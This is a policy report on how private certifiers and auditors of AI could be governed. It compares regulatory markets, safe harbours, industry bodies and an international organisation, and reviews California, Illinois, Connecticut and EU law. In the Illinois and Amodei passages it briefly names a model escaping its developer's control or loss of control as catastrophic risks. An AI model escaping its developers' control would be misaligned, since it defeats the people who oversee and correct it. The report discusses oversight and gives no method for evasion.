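| 1 to 3 | Audits of the training data | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
| 4 to 6 | Statistical tests of the system in use | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| 7 | Panels of people, like juries | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

A company that hires regulator 4 can sell in all three countries, though it may have to meet a different target in each. A company that prefers regulator 7 must give up selling in Japan or hire a second regulator. Governments keep control of their goals, and companies avoid a separate process for every market. The United States and China could each take part without accepting the other's standards.

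Medical device regulation provides some evidence that this can work. Starting in 1992, regulators from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and the EU tried to agree on uniform rules. They gave up in 2011, partly because the plan required too many legislatures to change their laws. Their successors created a single audit programme instead. A manufacturer hires one approved auditor, which checks the manufacturer against the rules of every participating country where it wants to sell. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the report.

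Clark and Hadfield report that the number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, with 14 auditors approved or on probation. Much of that growth may reflect Canada's decision to make the programme compulsory from 2019, and the figures don't measure whether the devices became safer. Clark and Hadfield also argue that an auditor would find it harder to win undue influence over five governments than over one.

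A small country would have less freedom in such a market than Japan does in the example. It would need experts to assess each regulator's methods, or it could copy a richer country's decisions. Clark and Hadfield see copying as a benefit for poorer countries but warn that all governments may do too little checking if too many rely on others. Companies might also press a country to license the regulator they already use, and a government that wanted their products might agree.

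### A voluntary certificate with a safe harbour

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes offering legal protection to developers that volunteer for certification. A legislature would create a commission to license private bodies. These bodies would write safety and security standards, audit each participating developer once a year and certify those that complied. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (civil claims for injury or damage) over harm that users caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model.

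Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators do not have to compensate the victims of fraud committed by phone. He argues that intelligence has so many uses that a developer could foresee almost any harm, and judges and juries without technical knowledge would end up writing the rules. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a phone company has little control over what callers say, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests.

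Under Ball's proposal, the public would have less control over the goal than in a regulatory market. The commission would check that applicants were competent and independent of the industry, but it would not have broad power to make rules. The private bodies would decide what counted as safe enough, at least until lawmakers had enough data on actual harm to set targets.

The commission could discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier by revoking that certifier's licence, which would remove the safe harbour from all its clients. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. If each client had an independent 2 per cent chance a year of a failure serious enough for the certifier to lose its licence, a certifier with five clients would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of losing it each year. But if those five made up most of the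 industry, the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once, and developers would know that. The threat is therefore most believable against small certifiers, which matter least because they cover little of the industry.

Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, promotes a similar model called independent verification organisations (IVOs). A government approves the private bodies, and developers who choose to use them receive legal protection in return. The idea has since entered legislation.

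A full safe harbour would block most victims' claims. Ball also considers limiting it to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Another option is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. This would leave victims a way to sue, but he thinks some developers might then decline to join.

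### Bodies that the industry runs or pays for

Companies could also begin without waiting for a law. Clark and Hadfield imagine a consortium of drone makers and their software suppliers that sets safety criteria, authorises certifiers and publishes the certificates. Some certifiers could be units of the member companies, subject to independence rules. The consortium would prepare to hand over supervision to a public agency once the scheme had been shown to work. However, members who wanted to keep running the scheme might delay the handover.

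Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, propose a body whose members would include both developers and outside evaluators. They worried that evaluators were not diverse enough, had the wrong incentives and often spent their effort in the wrong places. A consortium could divide up the evaluation work and coordinate the response to a dangerous result. But developers would help govern the body that tested them, so its voting rules would have to prevent them from controlling it, as the FSC's three chambers prevent timber companies from controlling the FSC.

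A more formal option is a private body that the industry funds and a public regulator supervises. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join and pay its fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of FINRA's rules, can overturn its penalties and can remove its directors for misconduct. In *Alpine Securities v FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

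If AI had such a body, developers could not take their fees to a more lenient rival. But a few companies would provide most of its money and might press for smaller budgets or friendlier rules. Its independence would depend on how closely the public regulator watched it.

The record of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suggests what can happen when that supervision is weak. The FAA let Boeing select and manage the employees who checked Boeing's aircraft on the agency's behalf. Clark and Hadfield link this arrangement to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, because the FAA had not properly overseen the development of new flight-control software. In 2015, government investigators had reported that one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people who did work for the agency and had reviewed only nine of them in a year. An independent certifier would have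 had less reason to please Boeing's managers, but an inspector with that workload could hardly have supervised the certifier well either.

### An organisation that certifies countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries and leave national regulators to supervise developers. Trade restrictions would back up the certification. In one version, each certified country would have to license large data centres, companies that train models above a certain computing threshold, and the training and release of those models. A data centre that rented computing power to an unlicensed developer would face penalties and could lose its licence. A country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would still punish violations itself.

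Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO should be a United Nations agency, an independent non-profit organisation or a partnership between governments and private groups. They note that private bodies are often faster and more effective, but broad government oversight brings greater legitimacy. They give the example of ICANN, which has administered its part of the internet well, although many governments object that nobody with proper authority oversees it.

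A private IAIO would need a board with technical knowledge and members from around the world. One model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which guarantees seats to the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. If the IAIO did the same for AI, seats could pass to other countries as they caught up. Leading states might refuse to join without such influence, but they are also the states that other countries would most need the organisation to stand up to.

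| Design | Who sets the goal | Who certifies | Who pays | Who can remove the certifier | How it crosses borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Each government | Licensed private bodies | Developers | The government that issued the licence | Each country issues its own licence |
| Safe harbour or IVO | Lawmakers in outline, private bodies in detail | Licensed private bodies | Presumably developers | A government commission or similar authority | Other countries adopt or recognise the scheme |
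| Industry consortium | The consortium | Bodies it authorises | Presumably its members | The consortium | Companies use it voluntarily |
| Industry body on FINRA's model | The body, with a public regulator's approval | The body itself | Member companies | The public regulator | Other countries choose to recognise it |
| IAIO | The IAIO, with national regulators | The IAIO certifies countries | Presumably member states | Its governing board or members | Members restrict trade with uncertified countries |

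### Developers choosing their own referee

Developers who can choose their certifier may look for a lenient one, as some drivers in Chile seem to have done with car inspections. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not quality, because any that missed the government's goals would lose its licence. This works only if the government can measure the outcome and is willing to revoke licences. Governments could not credibly threaten credit rating agencies in this way, because so many laws relied on their ratings.

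Making it hard to switch regulators, however, weakens competition between them. Under a 2007 law, an independent board in England and Wales approves the bodies that regulate lawyers. There were nine such bodies when Clark and Hadfield wrote, but each mostly covered one profession, and a solicitor who wanted a different regulator might have to retrain. The regulators therefore competed very little and kept most of their old methods.

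In a regulatory market, developers therefore need to switch certifiers often enough to encourage better methods, but not so often that certifiers profit from leniency. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would address the leniency but remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to improve the tests. For frontier models, the evidence seems to favour assignment, because a better test is of little use if the developer can avoid it by choosing another certifier.

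Mandatory insurance would give the certifier, in this case the insurer, a financial stake in safety. The developer would remain liable for harm and have to buy cover, so an insurer that accepted careless testing would have to pay the resulting claims. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024) combines compulsory insurance with strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was. For dangers too large to insure, Weil would let courts award extra damages after a smaller accident that could have been much worse.

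Ball doubts that liability would work so smoothly. In the 1980s, uncertainty about American court awards left vaccine makers, day-care providers and many others unable to get or afford insurance. He notes that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Lawsuits also tend to target the richest company involved, which may not be the one most at fault.

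Insurers also have little reason to care about losses above a policy's limit. If better testing reduced the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, it would save society an expected $50 million a year, but would save an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion only $1 million. Insurance is therefore more promising for common, moderate harms than for the disasters that most worry governments.

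The two approaches could work together if the insurer chose and paid the certifier. The underwriters at Lloyd's coffee house did much the same when they organised their own ship surveys. Certifiers would still compete, but for business from insurers, which lose money when a certificate is wrong.

### Speed and cost

Certification could also slow developers down. Ball says companies update their models almost weekly, so a certifier that had to approve every version would either cause constant delays or stop checking carefully. He also opposes rules that apply to all models above a fixed amount of computing power. The amount used for today's most advanced models soon becomes ordinary, and the rules would then cover small companies that might be unable to comply. Such rules can also miss important models, as some did when developers found ways to improve a model's reasoning after its initial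 training.

He proposes certifying the company, including its research practices and all its models, and using automated monitoring between audits. This would be quicker, but it has the same weakness as management certificates, which provide little information about what a particular model can do. A certifier could instead agree with the developer in advance which changes, such as giving the model access to new tools, require new tests. The developer could then make minor corrections immediately.

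Ball expects private bodies to define and enforce rules more cheaply than a government would, but he offers this as a theory, without figures. The case for lower costs is stronger when one audit satisfies several countries, as with medical devices. Ball also argues against leaving AI to the courts because every month matters in the competition with China. The same argument would count against any certifier that took months to decide.

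### Who would trust an American certifier?

Most of these proposals and many of the leading developers come from the United States. Other countries could see a body that American companies fund and American officials supervise as a way to protect those companies. Ball thinks private bodies can work across borders more easily than governments. He sees no current path to global governance, and suggests that America first build a system at home that others could adopt.

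Countries that had no part in designing such a system may be reluctant to adopt it. Clark and Hadfield list narrow membership among the weaknesses of the failed effort on medical devices, which left out most of Asia as well as patients and hospitals. A regulatory market addresses this problem better than a single American body would, because each country decides which certifiers to license. But foreign governments might still worry that the US government could pressure certifiers based there.

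A Chinese certifier would face similar suspicion. According to Hadfield and Clark, Chinese law requires private companies to maintain a Communist Party organisation, which lets the state see their work directly. Developers elsewhere would hesitate to show a Chinese certifier their unreleased models. Certifiers from at least two countries might therefore be necessary, even where a single one would be cheaper.

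### Secrets, and the tests that states should do themselves

Some tests involve information that no private body should hold without close state control. A tester checking whether a model could help make a biological weapon has to know which answers would be useful. Testing can also reveal how a developer trains its models, information that rival companies and foreign intelligence services would like to have.

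In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes from other industries to work out how to divide the testing of AI between public and private bodies. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the tests most critical to safety, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit a developer's management and security and run black-box tests, in which the tester only sends the model inputs and examines its answers. They base this division on the scale of the risk, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of verifying developers' claims.

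The public bodies would need extensive access to models and facilities, and in places as large as the EU or the United States they might need hundreds of staff. Few other countries could afford that. Under regulatory markets or a safe harbour, private bodies would do most of the testing, so both designs would have to change to follow this advice.

Trager and colleagues would limit the spread of secrets by having home governments inspect their own developers. Some secrets would still reach the IAIO, because its staff need to understand the latest methods to write good standards. To decide how much computing power should trigger an inspection, for example, they would have to know how efficiently developers can now use it.

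Keeping the most sensitive tests within governments weakens accountability. Other countries would have to trust the home government's report on the tests that matter most to them, even though that government may want its companies to succeed. The government could let foreign experts watch the procedure without seeing the dangerous answers, much as accreditors watch certifiers at work. The experts could confirm that the test took place and that nobody changed the pass mark, but they would still have to take the quality of the questions largely on trust.

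### A wrongly certified model in a third country

Suppose an American certifier approves a model after skipping tests of whether it can help with cyberattacks. Criminals then use the model to shut down hospitals in Kenya, which has no contract with the developer or the certifier. Under the IAIO, the American regulator would have licensed the model based on the same faulty assessment.

| Who could act | With a safe harbour | With the IAIO |
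|---|---|---|
| The hospitals | Sue the developer in America if it was at least grossly negligent; perhaps sue the certifier | Sue under whatever liability law America has adopted |
| Kenya's government | Ban the model; ask the American commission to investigate | Ban the model; complain to the American regulator and the IAIO |
| American authorities | Revoke the certifier's licence, which removes protection from all its clients | Penalise the developer or withdraw its licence |
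| An international body | Nobody | The IAIO can review America's certification and, in the end, withdraw it |

With a safe harbour, the hospitals would probably have to show that the developer knew tests were missing or ignored obvious signs that they were. An American statute would not bind a Kenyan court, but the developer might own nothing in Kenya, and American courts might refuse to enforce a Kenyan judgment. The commission could punish the certifier severely, but it would answer to American lawmakers and could ignore Kenya's request.

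The IAIO would give Kenya somewhere to complain, and perhaps a vote, but its strongest penalty would fall on a whole country. If it withdrew America's certificate, members would have to stop importing American AI products, including those their hospitals used. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could weaken or end if a key state left. The IAIO would therefore be more likely to ask the American regulator to correct its procedures, and the hospitals would still have to go to court to get any compensation.

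Kenya could act alone under either design. After a Russian airliner crashed in Egypt in 2015, Britain stopped all flights to and from the airport the plane had left, without waiting for an international ruling. Trager and colleagues point out that other countries can follow such a decision. A ban by Kenya would carry less weight than one by Britain, and it would be hard to enforce against criminals who reach the model over the internet.

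A smaller remedy would help Kenya more than the power to punish an entire country. The rules could let any state with evidence of serious harm demand a review of one certificate, suspend that certificate during the review and require the certifier to publish its reasons. In a regulatory market, Kenya could also write these duties into the certifier's Kenyan licence. The certifier could refuse them by giving up its Kenyan business, so Kenya would do better to set the same terms jointly with its neighbours.

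## Laws and official agreements that give private AI certifiers a role

In 2026 several American states turned parts of these designs into law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 had already given private certifiers a role, though only for certain uses and products.

### California: auditors without a required audit

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), the expert private bodies that Fathom promotes. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that the framework was a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

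SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028. Applicants must show competence and submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account factors such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence.

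An IVO may charge a market rate to the developers it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing a model, but a developer can still switch to a more lenient IVO the next year, which was the larger problem in the studies of factory and car inspections.

Developers don't have to use an independent verification organization (IVO), and those that do get little legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Courts would probably have treated such an audit as relevant anyway, and an audit that found problems could help the plaintiff.

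Suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance each year of facing a $100 million lawsuit, and a 30 per cent chance of losing it. An audit that cut the chance of losing to 25 per cent would save the developer an expected $0.5 million a year. A full safe harbour would save $3 million a year. With these invented figures, a developer would pay $1 million for an audit only if it came with the safe harbour. California has kept victims' claims almost intact, which gives developers less reason to volunteer for audits.

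An earlier version of SB 813 would have given the state more control over the standard. A July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), describes a seven-member commission that would have published minimum and advanced safety standards. IVOs would have needed the ability to verify that a system's level of risk was appropriate. Fathom sponsored that version, and technology trade associations opposed it.

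The final law has no commission. Working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, will help the agency identify standards, but the law does not require anyone to set a limit on risk. California has therefore adopted Hadfield and Clark's licensed certifiers without the government-set outcome that the certifiers were meant to achieve.

AB 1405 has a wider reach. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term covers only audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks might fall outside it. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the rule too broadly, as a ban on all unregistered AI audits.

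Registration is less demanding than approval. An auditor must describe its services, list any accreditations and explain its procedures, but the law does not require the state to check the auditor's competence first. The agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

Registered auditors cannot audit their own work. They also cannot assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the client, had a major part in the audited work during the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or negotiating such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could write a lenient report and apply to the client as soon as the audit ends.

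The auditor gives its report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require either to publish it or send it to the state. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor after giving it a chance to respond. But outsiders who have not seen a report will struggle to find fault with it, so complaints will have to come mostly from insiders. The law bars auditors from retaliating against employees who complain.

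According to the committee's analysis, California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits as of July. The state will therefore have a register and a designation for AI auditors before it requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own plan

Illinois will require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, starting on 1 January 2028. The requirement is part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as the third state law, after California's and New York's, to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. The other two laws have no equivalent audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois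 Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, sets out how the audit would work. Each large developer of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks where one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own plan.

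The developer chooses the thresholds in that plan, so it could accept a high level of risk, follow the plan exactly and receive a clean audit. Management certificates have the same weakness. Publishing the plan provides some protection because critics can object to a weak threshold, but the auditor has no power to change the threshold.

Under the amendment, the auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read these on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If these officials ask for the report, the developer may still redact it to protect, for example, trade secrets. The officials who enforce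 the law could therefore know less than the auditor, unless they use other powers to investigate.

The audit clause bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids fees that depend on the result. It also requires auditors to have experience with experts in the safety of frontier models. But it gives no public body the job of approving auditors or the power to disqualify them. The attorney general could presumably take action against a developer that hired an obviously unqualified auditor, but the auditor could keep working for other developers.

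Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. A developer might care more about a published report of serious failings, particularly if its customers or insurers read it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a stricter system in a June 2026 essay, which the California committee quotes. He proposes that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei cites the Federal Aviation Administration as an example, although its reliance on Boeing's own staff also shows how such a system can go wrong.

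Testing models would provide more useful information than checking whether a company followed its plan, but it is harder to do well. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), evaluators struggle to design tests that reliably measure what they intend, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. Illinois chose to have auditors check whether companies follow their plans, which may be the only audit that existing firms could carry out by 2028.

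Supporters often compare AI auditors to accountants. The Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills, cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the firm that had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the risk of ruin had not made Arthur Andersen careful enough, and in 2002 Congress set up a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Neither California nor Illinois has provided for routine inspections of AI auditors, so both states are relying on auditors' concern for their reputations, much as American investors did before Enron.

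### Connecticut's pilot and the question of federal law

Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot of IVOs in SB 5, which became law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. The legislature then replaced that section with a similar one in HB 5222, according to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that the pilot will last four years.

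As Fathom describes the pilot, the state sets safety goals, and its Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five IVOs, which develop technical criteria and check AI products against them. A developer whose product passes can display a seal and use the result as evidence in a private lawsuit. The pilot is closer than California's law to Hadfield and Clark's proposal because a public authority chooses the goals. Fathom's chief executive, who has promoted the model for years, calls the pilot a "proof of concept", but it has not yet produced results.

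With at most five IVOs, the department could compare their work more easily than California could supervise an open register. The department could also send the same product to two of them. But a small voluntary trial will probably attract developers that expect to pass, so a high pass rate would be weak evidence of how the system would treat a reluctant company. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent and whether to recognise other states' schemes.

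Virginia's legislature has only ordered a study of whether the state should license AI auditors, but the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

Developers could eventually face different audits in many states. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits done for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. The Illinois amendment lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if that standard also requires independent audits. This gives developers a reason to support a federal law that requires such audits. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI has said it would prefer a federal requirement, but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

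### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives some private certifiers, called notified bodies, more power than any of these state laws do, because a developer may need their approval to sell a product. An authority in each member state designates and monitors these bodies. A notified body cannot help develop high-risk AI systems or advise on them, and it must carry liability insurance unless the state accepts liability.

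Before a new body can start certifying, the member state must notify the Commission and the other members. They have two weeks to object if the body is accredited, and two months if it relies on other evidence of competence. The chance to object matters because a certificate from a lenient body in one country would be valid in all the others.

The national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can also investigate a notified body, ask the member state to act, and withdraw the designation itself if the state refuses. Because closing a certifier with many clients is difficult, the Act allows properly issued certificates to remain valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

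Developers still choose their notified body, as PIP chose TÜV Rheinland. A body that refuses or withdraws a certificate must tell the others, so that developers can't easily try one after another. The Act also requires each body to offer a way to appeal, which helps developers it has refused but not people who think it approved a dangerous system.

Most providers of high-risk systems will never need a notified body. The Act has different rules for different uses:

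| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometrics, where the provider fully applies recognised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, where such standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities | A public authority in place of a notified body |
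| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore declare for itself that the software complies. Public authorities can check it later and order it off the market, but no independent body has to assess it before it is sold.

A system needs a new assessment if its provider changes it substantially. Changes that a learning system makes to itself after release do not require one if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment, so the provider has to predict how the system might change.

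### How a private standard becomes a presumption of compliance

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, for instance that a system must be appropriately accurate and secure. Private standards bodies supply the detail. The Commission asks two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard, which their committees draft and approve. The Commission then decides whether the standard meets the Act's requirements and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, authorities presume that any system following the standard complies with the requirements the standard covers.

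A provider may ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way, but this is usually harder. Authorities can act against a system that follows the standard if they find it dangerous. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard, and the Commission can write its own specifications if the private bodies fail to produce an adequate one. The EU therefore has more formal control over these private standard-setters than it has over ISO. The ruling on toy standards also makes their standards easier for the public to obtain.

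Governments would still find it hard to correct every questionable choice. A committee writing a standard on bias might have to decide which differences in error rates between men and women are tolerable. That choice is partly political, and the committees are drawn mostly from industry. The Commission can reject the finished text, but its staff would have to notice the problem and accept a delay.

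The standards have taken longer than planned, which was one reason for postponing the Act's requirements. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It moved the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Although no government gave it the power to do so, a private committee can therefore help delay a public law by missing its deadline.

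### General-purpose models in the EU

The European Commission, through its AI Office, directly supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Notified bodies do not certify these models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

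The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The voluntary code of practice also asks its signatories to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or no qualified evaluator can be found. But these evaluators only provide evidence, and the Commission decides whether the company has complied.

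This roughly follows Stein and colleagues' advice to keep the most important tests close to government. It also means that the EU offers little evidence about how private certification of frontier models would work. A notified body might examine a medical device that contains a general-purpose model, but its certificate would cover only the device, not everything else the model can do.

### The rules compared

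The table compares the two California laws, the Illinois audit as the May amendment describes it, and the EU's notified bodies.

| | California, SB 813 | California, AB 1405 | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the certifier | State agency | Nobody; the auditor registers | Nobody; the developer appoints it | National authority, subject to objections from the Commission and other states |
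| Independence and payment | No control by the client; fee cannot depend on the result | No conflicting interests; reasonable fees allowed | No financial interest; fee cannot depend on the result | No development or consulting work; the provider chooses the body |
| What the certifier or developer discloses | IVO reports yearly on methods and relevant funding changes | Auditor publishes its procedures; the client gets the audit report | Developer publishes a summary and redacted report | Body reports certificates and refusals to its authority, and refusals to other bodies |
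| Who can withdraw approval | State agency | State agency can remove it from the register | Nobody | National authority or, as a last resort, the Commission |
| What the developer gains | Evidence in a lawsuit | An audit report | Fulfilment of a legal duty | Access to the EU market, where the law requires a certificate |
| Foreign certifiers | No specific rule; similar audits may count | No specific rule; they must register | No specific rule | Allowed if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet equivalent requirements |

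The last row matters most for an international certifier. The three state laws do not exclude foreign bodies, but they do not automatically recognize certificates issued abroad. The EU has a clear route for foreign certifiers, but it depends on a trade or recognition agreement between governments. A certifier from a country without one must either persuade that country to negotiate an agreement, or set up a subsidiary in the EU and apply there.

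### Promises in Washington and plans in London

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that broke it would mainly face embarrassment. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but a company might argue that it made this promise to the president, not to its customers.

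An external auditor could still be useful if it published its findings. An auditor that reported privately to the board would help directors more than the public, and foreign governments would learn very little. The accord covers some of the companies that a certifier would most need to reach, so it could be a starting point for a binding rule. It could also weaken the case for one if politicians came to think the problem was solved.

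Britain's Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap of September 2025 favoured professional certification for the individuals who assess AI, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics. The government thought it too early to rely on accrediting firms, partly because agreed standards were lacking, and promised £11 million for research into better methods. Accountancy and medicine developed in a similar way, but an individual qualification does little to protect an honest auditor whose employer wants to keep a large client.

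The roadmap is a policy paper and gives no certificate legal effect. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Until ministers propose such legislation, British auditors will depend on customer demand.

### Voluntary recognition, delegated inspection and compulsory audit

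California and Connecticut use voluntary recognition, in which the state identifies competent certifiers and developers decide whether to hire them. The state's main power over a certifier is to withdraw its recognition. If developers gain little from hiring a recognised certifier, the certifier loses little when the state does so.

Delegated inspection lets a private body make a decision that affects whether a product can be sold, as notified bodies and classification societies do. The state has more power over the certifier, because withdrawing its designation can end that part of its business. The certifier also has more power over developers, which strengthens the case for appeals and judicial review. This arrangement depends on tests that are good enough to justify keeping a product off the market, and tests of frontier models may not yet be that good, unlike tests for corroded steel.

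Illinois requires a private audit but leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The auditor supplies evidence and cannot approve or ban a model. This suits a field in which the tests are unreliable, because a mistaken report does not automatically determine the outcome. However, Illinois does not provide for the supervision of auditors, which California and the EU have at least begun to do. It could fill much of this gap by accepting only auditors that a public authority has designated, perhaps including California's IVOs once they exist.

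A foreign government could use the Illinois audit without joining any scheme. It could require developers to provide the audit report before selling to its hospitals or ministries. The developer would already have paid for the audit, so the extra cost would be small, and a group of countries that asked together might obtain a less redacted copy. They would still have no control over the auditor, but they could ask the developer to explain any failing in the report and refuse to buy until it did.

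## The record of AI certifiers and outside evaluators so far

Few of these laws yet require anyone to hire an AI auditor, so private bodies have worked mostly for companies that volunteered to be assessed. These bodies include certifiers and outside evaluators. The evaluators, many of them non-profit research groups, test models or review a developer's claims about risk, and usually write a report instead of issuing a certificate.

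### Who holds a management certificate

Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to CEPA, which calls the standard AI's "first global trust mark". CEPA bases that description on how well known the holders are and gives no total number of certificates. Its list doesn't include Meta or xAI, but it may be incomplete. CEPA expects large companies to seek certification to both ISO/IEC 42001 and the new European standard, and thinks small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

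An executive at Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, told CEPA that standards had given the company structure for managing risk, data security and privacy. A satisfied user's opinion doesn't show that certified firms behave differently. To find out, researchers could compare similar firms before and after certification, as others did with logging concessions in Indonesia, and measure how many dangerous faults each firm found before release.

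Audits can also do little to change behaviour. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites evidence that New York City's law on hiring software was too narrow to change employers' practices much.

### AIUC-1: one company in several roles

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) developed it with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE. A consortium of more than 60 security executives from large companies also contributed. The audit firm Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor for the standard.

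Schellman collects evidence and writes a report. AIUC runs the technical tests, issues the certificate, and also offers insurance for AI agents. Testers put an agent through thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and repeat the tests every quarter. Frequent testing is an advantage over a yearly audit because an agent can change a lot in a year. But these details come from the companies selling the service, and the announcement included no results.

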